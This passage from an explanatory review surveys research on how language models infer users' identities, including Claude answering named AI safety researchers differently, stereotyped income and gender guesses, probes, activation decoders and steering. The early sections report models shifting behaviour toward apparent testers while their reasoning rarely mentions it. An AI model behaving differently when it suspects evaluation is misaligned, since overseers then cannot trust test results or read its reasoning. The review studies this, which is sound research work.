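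Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points and the model reasoned 25 points more often. For ordinary users, average confidence varied with a standard deviation of 0.45 points from sampling noise and 0.44 points from lasting differences between users. The combined standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{0.45^2 + 0.44^2} \approx 0.63$ points, so Askell's shift was nearly eight standard deviations.

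Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. By the same calculation, that is only about two and a half standard deviations, which is less remarkable in a comparison of 280 identities. The shift was 11 points with her published email address and 3.3 with one the researchers constructed from her name and employer. Claude was 14 points more suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results concern how a model reacts to a name, and they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

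Claude's answers to the twins shifted in the same direction as its answers to the well-known AI people, but less, so the employer explains part of the shift and the name adds to it. Fame alone doesn't explain the shift, because celebrities from outside AI hardly changed Claude's confidence. The pattern remained when the only clue to the user's identity was an email address.

Reading Claude's reasoning would not have revealed the effect. An automated judge found that the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84 per cent of 14,066 trials and mentioned being tested in 1.5 per cent. The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions. But when they turned reasoning off, the average fall in confidence was still about 80 per cent as large, so most of it didn't depend on written reasoning.

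Describing an unknown user's job was a poor substitute for naming a real researcher, because a developer who did this would partly be measuring evaluation awareness. When the researchers wrote that an unknown user tested Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.82 points, but for some of these users Claude mentioned being tested in its reasoning in up to 48 per cent of responses. Without reasoning, confidence fell by only 1.70 points.

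### From Claude to 24 models

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families, using the dilemmas and two versions of the grading task. She received lower confidence from 22 models and lower grades from 21 or 22, depending on the version of the grading task. After correction for the number of comparisons, 12 to 16 models showed a significant fall on each measure, and none showed a significant rise. Newer models didn't have consistently larger or smaller shifts.

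The newer models did mention the user less. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning texts and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent. A developer therefore can't infer that a new model treats everyone alike just because its reasoning doesn't mention the user.

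When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, the average shifts resembled Claude's, but different individuals had the largest shifts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ranked first, followed by an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Askell ranked 45th. A forecaster could therefore expect a new model to respond unusually to some safety researchers, but could not use another model's results to predict which ones.

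The study probably overstates how much identity matters across all tasks. After a pilot, the researchers expanded the tasks and chose the models that had shown an effect. They dropped tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a transcript showed cheating, because user identity made no detectable difference there. Some of the grading effect may be easy to remove, since three of the four detailed marking guides they tested closed the gap. Most outcomes are Claude's stated opinions, and the researchers didn't check whether it would act differently in a real dilemma.

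Even so, the results matter for forecasting from tests, because the people who test models often work in AI. Answers that a safety researcher collects from her own account may differ from those her company's customers would get. She can check by rerunning some of the tests under invented, ordinary identities. But tests that use only invented identities can't show how the model treats a person it recognises.

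### Stereotypes that only some answers use

A smaller, informal test in 2026 suggests that the effect of a guess depends on the subject. The tester asked GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 to invent stories about characters identified only by name. The models gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. Yet when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, every answer assumed $4,000 a month.

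That assumed income is a revealed belief, meaning a user attribute assumed in an answer, whether or not it is stated there. It can differ from the model's answer to a direct question about the attribute. The tester wrote two conversations in which one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Both users then asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When the tester later asked about the users' current incomes, Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second.

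Requests about taste gave a different result. The models recommended more romance novels when a message included a greeting and a smiling emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when the request was blunt. They later described the user who sent the greeting and emoji as probably a woman. The tester thinks post-training has taught models to ignore such guesses where using them would look like discrimination, but to use them where doing so would pass as personalisation.

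This fits the examples, but there were few of them, and an emoji may suggest a light-hearted mood as well as a gender. Tonneau and colleagues' results fit it only partly. GPT-5.2's guesses about a user's race had no detectable relationship with its health or legal advice, but they were associated with a $1,239 difference in recommended salaries. Giving lower grades because a well-known researcher is asking would not count as personalisation either.

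Instructions can also stop a model from acting on its guess about the user. In another informal test, a developer's instructions to DeepSeek V4 Pro described the user as a child, although the user was discussing pensions and a wife's maternity leave. The model's reasoning described these as adult concerns, but it continued to explain everything in a child's terms.

A model's skill at guessing incomes is weak evidence for predicting how it will advise rich and poor users. A developer has to test each kind of request separately, under the instructions the finished product will use.

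### Six clues for the same person

Weeber and colleagues tested how much a result depends on the choice of clue. They created ten personas, each defined by a single fact about age, gender or race, and conveyed each fact in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the developer's instructions or the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, written by either a real person or a language model. Seven models answered 1,666 questions, producing over 10 million responses.

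In one example, Gemma-3-27B answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user. When users stated their gender in the message, it answered no to women, men and non-binary people. When the clue to their gender came from an earlier conversation, it answered yes to all three groups.

The researchers looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the developer's instructions produced such differences in one combination, and explicit statements by the user produced them in 20. Real conversations, the most natural of the six clues, produced them in nine. Only two of those nine results exactly matched another clue's result on which groups differed. The answers were very similar overall, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between clues, so the differences are mostly small. The models tested are fairly old; the best known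 is GPT-4o mini.

Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-5.2 and two small open models. Changes in the answers correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of clue was the same, but at only 0.66 between different types of clue for users of the same race. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, Black users appeared to get the better outcome with one clue and White users with another. A test using a single clue would have found a different direction of racial bias from the majority of clues 32 per cent of the time.

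A forecast therefore has to weight each kind of clue by how often real users give it, just as the rate of age bias in staff assignments depended on how many requests included ages. Weeber and colleagues warn that explicit statements, which are less common in real conversations, may make the effect look larger than it is.

Different clues give different results partly because some carry almost no information about the user. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 per cent of the time from an explicit statement, 9 to 36 per cent from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2 per cent from an earlier conversation. Prompts with different clues also differ in other ways, such as reading level, which was related to the answers in every combination of task and model, even after the researchers controlled for race.

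OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Outcomes for dialect speakers were 4 and 8 per cent higher on two tasks and 8 per cent lower on the third. The wording may have affected the answers without any guess about race, or the model may have encoded something that its stated guesses didn't show. Comparing answers can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also examine the model's activations.

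## Reading the model's picture of its user from its activations

A language model can be mistaken about its user, so anyone who tries to read its user model has to decide whether to predict the user's actual traits or the traits the model attributes to the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes a chatbot with a display that estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. When one participant, a man, asked for advice on an outfit, the display showed him as female and the chatbot suggested dresses. The display was wrong about the man but consistent with the chatbot's answers. The paper reports several similar cases.

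A researcher can ask the model about the user, look for assumptions about the user in its later answers, train a probe on its activations, or train an activation decoder. The first two methods require only access to the chatbot. Probes and decoders require access to the model's internals, but they can detect information that the model doesn't put into words. It is harder to show that this information amounts to a picture of the user, because activations also encode what the user wrote, and the wording alone may reveal the attribute being studied.

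### Asking the model

Asking a model directly about its user measures what it will state. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a 2025 study from Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for the user's gender after real conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose participants had also filled in a survey about themselves. The 8-billion-parameter version named the right gender 56 per cent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 26 per cent of the time when the question was open and 6 per cent when it included a list of options.

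Random guesses of "man" or "woman" would be right about half the time, so the larger model was probably avoiding both answers. Choi and colleagues note that gender is a sensitive topic, and that the smaller model may have been trained less effectively to refuse. They suggest that asking models about their users could become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

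The way a question is asked can also determine the model's answer. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small, informal study in which a researcher gave Llama-3.2 3B 600 conversations and asked which age group each user belonged to. The model overwhelmingly chose "child", although some probes on its activations were 95 per cent accurate. The researcher concluded that the model had information about age that it could not report. But "child" was the first option listed, and when an answer named several groups, the researcher counted only the first, so a model that merely repeated the list would have been scored as answering "child" every time.

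### Inferring a belief from later answers

If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro without asking where the user lives. Its answer reveals an assumption about the user's country. One such answer could be a coincidence, so a researcher adds a different follow-up question, such as where to renew a driving licence, to each of several copies of the conversation and checks whether the answers imply the same country.

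Choi and colleagues automated this. They had GPT-4.1-mini read each answer and choose the attribute it assumed from a list that included "none of the above". They repeated the question with the options in different orders and averaged the probabilities that GPT-4.1-mini gave to each option:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{judge}}(a \mid y_i, \text{order } j)$$

Here $y_i$ is one of $N$ answers, $m$ is the number of orders, and $a$ is a value such as "female". If the judge's average probability for "female" is 0.9 on one answer and 0.5 on another, $p$ is 0.7. The value with the highest $p$ is the revealed belief.

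Models also have default assumptions, such as that a user lives in the United States. When Choi and colleagues built their training data, they therefore also asked the model the same question without any clue about the user. They kept an example only if the clue raised the probability of the right value.

A follow-up question meant to reveal the model's belief about the user can also create that belief. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. For the PRISM conversations, they found only two requests without a strong bias of this kind: a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and an obituary. Even these worked only for gender, and only with the smaller Llama model.

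A revealed belief is the most direct evidence of what a model assumes, because it comes from the model's answers, but it covers only the kind of question the researcher asked. Gemini's salary advice, for example, hardly reflected its own estimates of two users' incomes.

### Linear probes

At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of activations. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, the Meta model behind the dashboard, the list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

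$$p(\text{attribute} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1x_1+\ldots+\theta_dx_d)}}$$

The list of activations is $x$, the list of weights is $\theta$, and $d$ is the length of both.

A probe for "child" might read only three activations, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5. A message that produces the activations 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4 gives a sum of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88. Another message that produces −0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 gives a sum of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. To find the weights, a researcher collects conversations with known labels and adjusts $\theta$ until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier could compute the attribute on its own from whatever the activations contain.

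A probe's training labels determine what it measures. A probe trained on users' true ages will use anything in the activations that helps predict age, including clues that never affect the model's answers. If the labels are instead the beliefs the model reveals about its users, the probe learns to predict the model's assumptions, even when those assumptions are wrong.

For the dashboard, the researchers needed many conversations with users whose attributes were known, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900, assigning the user one attribute in each. They divided age into four groups, education and socioeconomic status into three each, and gender into two, after dropping a non-binary category because its generated conversations were poor. They then gave each conversation to Llama-2-Chat-13B, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and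 trained the probes on the activations at the sentence's last token.

On conversations held back from training, the probes were 98 per cent accurate for age, 94 per cent for gender, 96 per cent for education and 97 per cent for socioeconomic status. The researchers chose the best layer using these same conversations, which slightly inflates the figures.

Accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, but the inference is weak. For any one attribute, the same unfinished sentence follows every conversation, so the activations at its last token contain nothing about the user at the start of the network. Information from the conversation reaches that token only through the layers, so accuracy would rise with depth even if they only copied telltale words.

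The researchers also tried the display with 19 people, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. A display that always showed an adult woman with a degree would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the adult age group, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the researchers' display was more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

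### How much the wording gives away

A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well the attribute can be predicted without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the dashboard's conversations using only counts of words, pairs of words and short sequences of characters, weighted by how distinctive they are. No language model took part in the classification. This text baseline did about as well as the probes:

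| Attribute | Wording alone (95 per cent interval) | Main probes | Probes used for steering | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

Every score for the main probes falls within the interval for wording alone. The dashboard's researchers trained the steering probes at the end of the user's last message, without the unfinished sentence. All four steering probes scored slightly below the text baseline.

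This is unsurprising, because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the invented users to display their attributes. Garg's classifier was 91 to 98 per cent accurate even when it saw only the user's side of the conversation. Some of its clues came from the style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 88 per cent for age, 76 per cent for gender and 90 per cent for socioeconomic status. GPT-4, which had no training on these labels, agreed with the assigned age group in only 88 per cent of the conversations. The classifier's 98 per cent accuracy may therefore partly reflect writing habits of the two models that are unrelated to how real people of different ages write.

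Garg proposes measuring a probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a simple description of the input predicts the attribute, in this case the text baseline. The ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from the full input, and the gap between the two is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

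For gender, the probe scored 0.94 and the floor is 0.92. Nobody knows the true ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value:

$$U = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = 0.25$$

Garg's figure is 0.27, presumably because it uses unrounded accuracies. A score of 1 would mean the probe recovered everything the text baseline missed, and a negative score means it did worse than the baseline, as it did for education (−0.24). The score is unstable when the headroom is this small. If the gender probe had got five more of its 480 test conversations wrong, its score would have fallen by about half. Garg therefore relies on the raw accuracies for these attributes.

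Headroom can also vanish because the input reveals too little. If a user has only asked for two recipes, perhaps nobody could tell their age, so a probe's failure to do so would not show that the model lacks a user model. A fall in accuracy between invented and real conversations is therefore ambiguous. In a controlled task where Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 under new conditions, but the share of the headroom it recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the probe worked about as well as before.

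Other probes have passed this kind of test. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the location of a named place from Llama-2's activations. According to Garg, the spelling of the names explained 61 per cent of the variation in location for places around the world, while the probes explained 88 to 91 per cent, or about three-quarters of what spelling left unexplained. Llama-2's pre-training data may have included text about a town that isn't in the classifier's training examples, whereas a classifier given only letters has to guess that town's location from its spelling.

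A similar test for user attributes would need clues that the text baseline could not have learned. For example, users could mention kimchi in the training conversations and the hanbok, a traditional Korean dress, in the test conversations. A word-counting classifier could not connect the two. If a probe trained on the kimchi conversations classified the users who mentioned the hanbok as Korean, information the model had already learned must have contributed.

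Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model despite Garg's result. Because a chatbot usually learns about its user only through text, a probe could reach 98 per cent accuracy whether the model had formed an accurate picture of the user or merely stored the user's words. The dashboard's accuracies therefore can't establish which of these Llama-2-Chat does.

The same objection applies to later work that used these conversations. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* trained age probes on them, then applied the probes to conversations in which a second user takes over without warning. The probes usually identified the new user's age group within two turns. But in one example the topic changes from a pirate teddy bear to a memo about project deadlines, so a classifier that only counted words could also have detected the switch.

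### Decoders that answer questions in words

A probe can only predict the attribute it was trained on, so each attribute needs its own probe. An activation decoder is more flexible. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions in ordinary language about a model's activations. They trained a language model to do this using activations paired with questions and answers, much as researchers train models to answer questions about pictures.

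Choi and colleagues used this approach to ask what Llama 3.1 believes about its user. They built the training data in four steps.

1. They had language models write short instructions that reveal something about the user, such as that the user exercises a few times a month. Each instruction came with a user question that depends on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat. The set covered 80 attributes with between 3 and 20 values each.
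2. They gave each pair to Llama and kept it only if Llama's answers revealed the intended value. For the smaller model, 78,964 of 399,232 pairs passed, and for the larger one, 109,514 of 421,632.
3. They had two stronger models check the pairs again and write questions and answers about what Llama assumed, some open and some multiple-choice.
4. They recorded Llama's activations while it processed the user's question, but not those from the instruction.

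The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of added weights. It receives the recorded activations $h$ in place of a row of dummy tokens, followed by a question $q$ such as how often the model thinks the user exercises. Training adjusts the added weights to make the correct response $r$ more probable, by minimising the average of

$$-\log p_{\text{decoder}}(r \mid q, h)$$

The second step matters because it bases the labels on the beliefs that Llama's answers reveal. It discards an example if, say, the instruction describes a woman but Llama's answers don't reflect this. When Choi and colleagues skipped this filtering, the decoder generally read beliefs less accurately, although the unfiltered data was also of lower quality in other ways.

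Leaving out the instruction's activations prevents the decoder from reading the instruction directly. But Llama is a transformer, so its activations at the question about calories may still carry a copy of the earlier words about exercise, which the decoder could read whether or not Llama treats them as a fact about the user.

### Tests on new attributes and real conversations

Choi and colleagues kept six attributes out of the main decoder's training: gender, age group, religion, region, employment and marital status. They tested the decoder on these attributes, on the real PRISM conversations, and on a second invented set in which users describe themselves indirectly, for example by mentioning that they eat kimchi stew every morning without naming a country.

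The decoder usually matched or beat asking Llama an open question, even for attributes it had not been trained on. The exception was the self-descriptions that hinted at a user's country, occupation or religion. Asking Llama multiple-choice questions was often competitive with the decoder. The decoder's advantage was largest on gender, which Llama may be reluctant to discuss.

For the smaller Llama model, the decoder correctly identified PRISM users' gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model. That is a modest gain for a method that requires tens of thousands of training examples. For the larger model, the decoder was right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 26 and 6 per cent for direct questions, but always guessing the same gender might have done as well.

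The decoder matched the smaller model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, much more often than it matched the user's true gender. The researchers could measure this only where the life summary and the obituary pointed to the same gender. A version of the decoder that had seen gender in its synthetic training data also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' true genders. A probe trained on true attributes, like the dashboard's, can therefore miss some of the model's wrong assumptions about the user.

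Researchers would need two further comparisons to show that the 73 per cent figure comes from reading a belief. The first is with a decoder that always gives the same answer, which would also score well if Llama assumed one gender in most of these conversations. The second is with another copy of Llama, trained on the same questions but given the conversation's text instead of the activations. The decoder started as a copy of Llama, so if it can recover some of the user's words from the activations, it may make the same guess from them as Llama, including the same mistakes. Choi and colleagues compared their decoder with probes and direct questions, neither of which rules out such guessing.

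A decoder can read some of a user's attributes without training data about users. Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on the more general questions that Pan and colleagues had used. It was almost perfect on the self-descriptions and about as good as the specialised decoder on PRISM, but it was worse at changing Llama's behaviour.

For that purpose, the researchers adjusted the activations until the decoder's answer changed, for instance from female to male, and then put the changed activations back into Llama. Llama's answers usually changed to match when the decoder read every layer, but changed much less when it read a single middle layer, although both decoders read attributes about equally well. Separately, the researchers strengthened small groups of neurons linked to France, India or South Korea. Llama became more likely to assume that the user came from that country, and both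 decoders' readings shifted to match, though neither had been trained on such changes. This is better evidence than reading accuracy alone that the decoders' readings are connected to Llama's behaviour.

### A decoder limited to a few concepts

An activation decoder's answer does not show which part of the activations it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by passing the activations through a short list of concepts before the decoder receives them. An encoder compares the activations $a$ at each token with 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 strongest matches and sets the others to zero:

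$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ contains the directions, $b$ adjusts each score, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns them back into activations for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to keep information that could help with many questions.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder received Llama-3.1-8B's activations from 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16. They then trained only the decoder on questions about users, excluding questions about gender and age. On those two attributes, the decoder eventually did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations.

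The benefit is that a person can read an automatically generated description of each active concept. In one example, an instruction stated that the user was a woman, and the user asked about brain fog. The active concepts included one for female nouns and pronouns. In another, the instruction mentioned male-pattern genetic predispositions, and the listed concepts were for the men's names Jeff and Luis. Neither concept clearly represents a belief that the user is male. Because the encoder learned to pass on whatever helps predict the next words, a concept may reflect the subject of the text more than the person who wrote it.

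### Controls for a claimed reading

A researcher who claims to have read a user model from activations should be able to show the following.

1. The reading has a stated target, either the user's true attribute or the model's revealed belief. If the target is the belief, the reading should agree with it in conversations where the model is wrong about the user.
2. The reading is more accurate than always giving the commonest answer. The dashboard's trial with 19 people would have failed this check.
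3. The reading beats a text baseline with the same training and test conversations. For an activation decoder, the baseline should include a language model that trains on the same questions and receives the text.
4. Activations add something to the wording. A classifier that receives both should predict the attribute better than one that receives the wording alone.
5. The accuracy holds up on conversations by new writers, preferably real people, and falls less than the text baseline does. The researcher should choose the layer and other settings before looking at these conversations.
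6. The reading follows the writer and not the subject. The age probes on Llama-3.2 3B consistently took "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" for a child's message. "My son likes dinosaurs and eating candy" has nearly the same words, but the writer is probably an adult.
7. The same method does worse on an untrained copy of the model. Garg notes that even networks with random weights can support accurate probes, so this comparison shows how much of the accuracy depends on what the model has learned.
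8. Changing the activations behind the reading changes the model's answers in the expected way.

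## Testing whether that picture causes the answer

A probe can accurately read an attribute from activations that have no effect on the answer. In a deliberately simplified model, suppose the recommended salary depends on the activations $h$ only through a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, while a probe reads the user's gender from a different sum, $\theta\cdot h$. If a researcher moves the activations a distance $\alpha$ along the probe's direction, with $\theta$ scaled to length 1, the salary changes by

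$$w\cdot(h+\alpha\theta) - w\cdot h = \alpha\,(w\cdot\theta)$$

If the two directions are at right angles, $w\cdot\theta$ is zero. Moving the probe's reading from male to female would then leave the salary unchanged, even if the probe were right about every user.

Real networks are less tidy, but Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) that the same thing can happen in them by coincidence. A correlation between a model's picture of the user and its answers has a similar weakness, because the user's wording could produce both. Cheng and colleagues found such correlations for sycophancy and also report evidence that the link is causal. Researchers test for a causal link by changing the model's activations while keeping the user's words the same.

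### Following a clue through the model

Causal mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its effects through intermediate variables, called mediators. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may affect the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig and colleagues applied this idea to language models, with activations as the mediators. Researchers can run the same model on the same text repeatedly and swap in different activations each time, while a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

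Suppose a researcher wants to know why a smiling emoji makes a model recommend more romance novels. She runs the request with and without the emoji, then reruns each version with the gender-related activations taken from the other.

| Text of the request | Source of the gender-related activations | Chance of a romance novel |
|---|---|---|
| Without emoji | Request without emoji | 0.20 |
| With emoji | Request with emoji | 0.50 |
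| With emoji | Request without emoji | 0.30 |
| Without emoji | Request with emoji | 0.38 |

Let $y(c,z)$ be the chance for text $c$ and activations $z$, with 1 for the emoji and 0 for its absence. The three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= y(c_1,z_1)-y(c_0,z_0) = 0.30\\
\text{direct} &= y(c_1,z_0)-y(c_0,z_0) = 0.10\\
\text{indirect} &= y(c_0,z_1)-y(c_0,z_0) = 0.18
\end{aligned}$$

Most of the emoji's effect passes through the activations. The remaining 0.02 comes about because the two routes interact. If the indirect effect had been zero, the model would have represented the user's gender without using it in its answer.

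Vig and colleagues studied how GPT-2 treats a person mentioned in a sentence, rather than a user. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4 per cent for "she" and 31.5 per cent for "he". The researchers then kept "nurse" in the text but set individual components of the model to the values they had in the "man" sentence. A small part of the network produced much of the effect on the pronoun.

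The method has a weakness when applied to users, because the copied activations contain everything the clue changed. If a user mentions working double shifts, the activations may carry the topic of work as well as a guess about income.

### Steering and its controls

A researcher can also steer the model without putting a clue about the user in the prompt, by shifting its activations along a direction that separates, for example, conversations with women from conversations with men. The direction can come from a probe's weights or, as with persona vectors, from the difference between two average activations.

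Almost any large enough push will change a model's answers, so the researcher should repeat the test with pushes of the same size in random directions. In the simplified salary model, a random push typically moves the salary about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as a push in the most effective direction, where $d$ is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that is one sixty-fourth. Real models can be much more sensitive to random pushes than this simplified model.

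Another control is to steer along an unrelated attribute. If pushing along the gender direction changes a budget as much as pushing along the income direction, the change has little to do with income.

The size of the steering change also matters. If a clue shifts the model's representation of the user's income by half a unit and the researcher shifts it by five, steering will exaggerate the clue's effect about tenfold, assuming the answer changes in proportion to the shift.

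### From clue to reading, and from reading to answer

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop poster, Chen, Wu and colleagues studied both parts of the causal chain in several open models. They measured how users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status affected probe readings. They then moved the activations along the probes' directions and compared the models' answers to 120 requests. They also deleted single words from users' messages to measure how much each word contributed to the reading.

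The probes were trained on conversations with invented users, so their accuracy on such conversations is weak evidence, as Garg's text baseline showed. The Reddit result is more persuasive because the probes identified real commenters' self-reported gender with 89.5 per cent accuracy without further training. But a word-counting classifier trained on the same invented conversations might also do well on Reddit, so this result needs a text baseline too.

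According to the poster, which gives no effect sizes, editing the user model had the same effects on answers as stating the attribute in the prompt. As the researchers gradually increased the models' representation of the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the suggested items also changed gradually. An edit that merely disrupted the model would be less likely to produce such an orderly change.

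According to the poster's heading, the user model is causal in every model tested, but in their abstract Chen and colleagues claim only that the analysis "suggests" a causal role. The more cautious wording is better because showing that clues change the reading, and that changing the activations changes the answer, doesn't establish how much of a clue's ordinary effect on the answer passes through the reading.

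### Hobbies that outweigh a stated identity

A model can favor a stereotype over what users have told it about themselves. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with the open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Some simulated users began by stating their age, gender, race or economic status. Over the next six turns, users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

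The researchers trained their probes only on the opening messages, so the probes could not have learned the stereotypes from their training data. They included a "no information" class for openings that revealed nothing. This design is better than training on invented users whose every message shows their group.

When users hadn't stated their race, Gemma's probe classified them as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time after stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4 per cent of the time after neutral ones. But when users asked directly about their own attributes, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 per cent of its answers. Less direct requests could reveal more. When one such user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Llama may have inferred that the user was Korean, or it may only have continued the earlier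 topics.

In other conversations, the topics contradicted what users had said about themselves. Gemma's probe often predicted the group stereotypically linked to the topics. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it predicted that group 56 to 74 per cent of the time and the stated group only 24 to 39 per cent. Llama was less affected, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. Only Gemma's answers to indirect questions also changed consistently, with mentions of the stereotyped gender rising by 8 to 26 percentage points.

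As a remedy, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered each model towards the group the user had stated, by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. By the end of the conversation, the models gave that group the highest probability among the options in more than 77 per cent of cases, and for many groups in every case. They also mentioned it more often in their answers. When the researchers steered too strongly, the answers contained only the group's name. The added direction may therefore represent the word for the group as much as a belief about the user.

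When users had said nothing about themselves, steering the model towards "no information" mostly failed to stop it from guessing their group. Its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned the "no information" class from openings in which users said nothing about themselves, so its direction may represent "the user has not stated a group" and have little effect on what the model infers later. Developers can't assume that steering along such a direction will stop a model from guessing.

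### Tracing film recommendations

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) measured how closely changes in a model's activations follow changes in its answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained clues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and the other contained neutral details. Both ended with a request for five films. The study used 50 pairs for each of nine demographic groups and tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

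They measured the change in recommendations by the difference in meaning between the films' plot summaries and by the increase in the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the group in question. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's labels 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 63 per cent for age. Clues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while clues that the user was white changed none.

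To choose which layers to examine, Yan and colleagues copied the last token's activations, one layer at a time, from the conversation with clues into the neutral one. They then calculated how much of the difference between the models' next-word predictions this removed. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero, the score for a layer is

$$1-\frac{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\,p_{\text{clue}})}{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{neutral}},\,p_{\text{clue}})}$$

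JSD measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If copying reduces the distance from 0.20 to 0.05, the score is 0.75. A high score doesn't by itself show that the copied activations represent the user. In the final layer, the last token's activations determine the next word's probabilities, so copying them would transfer the clue's whole effect regardless of what they represented.

In the ten highest-scoring layers, the researchers measured the size of the change that the clues caused:

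$$s=\frac{\lVert A_{\text{clue}}-A_{\text{neutral}}\rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{query}}\rVert}$$

$A_{\text{query}}$ is the activation for the film request alone. Larger changes in the activation tended to go with larger changes in the recommendations. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Llama-3-8B with clues that the user was Asian. For clues that the user was Black, the correlations with the change in plot summaries ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. Where the recommendations hardly changed, the correlations were much weaker.

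This signal doesn't show which group the model associates with the user. A conversation full of unusual topics could produce both a large change in activations and unusual films. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a demographic guess from the topics that go with it, and don't claim that the model first infers the user's identity. To use the signal on a real conversation, a developer would also have to write a neutral version for comparison.

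### Clues in combination

Real users give several clues at once. For conversations with clues to two attributes, Yan and colleagues fitted the combined change in activations as a weighted sum of the changes from each attribute alone:

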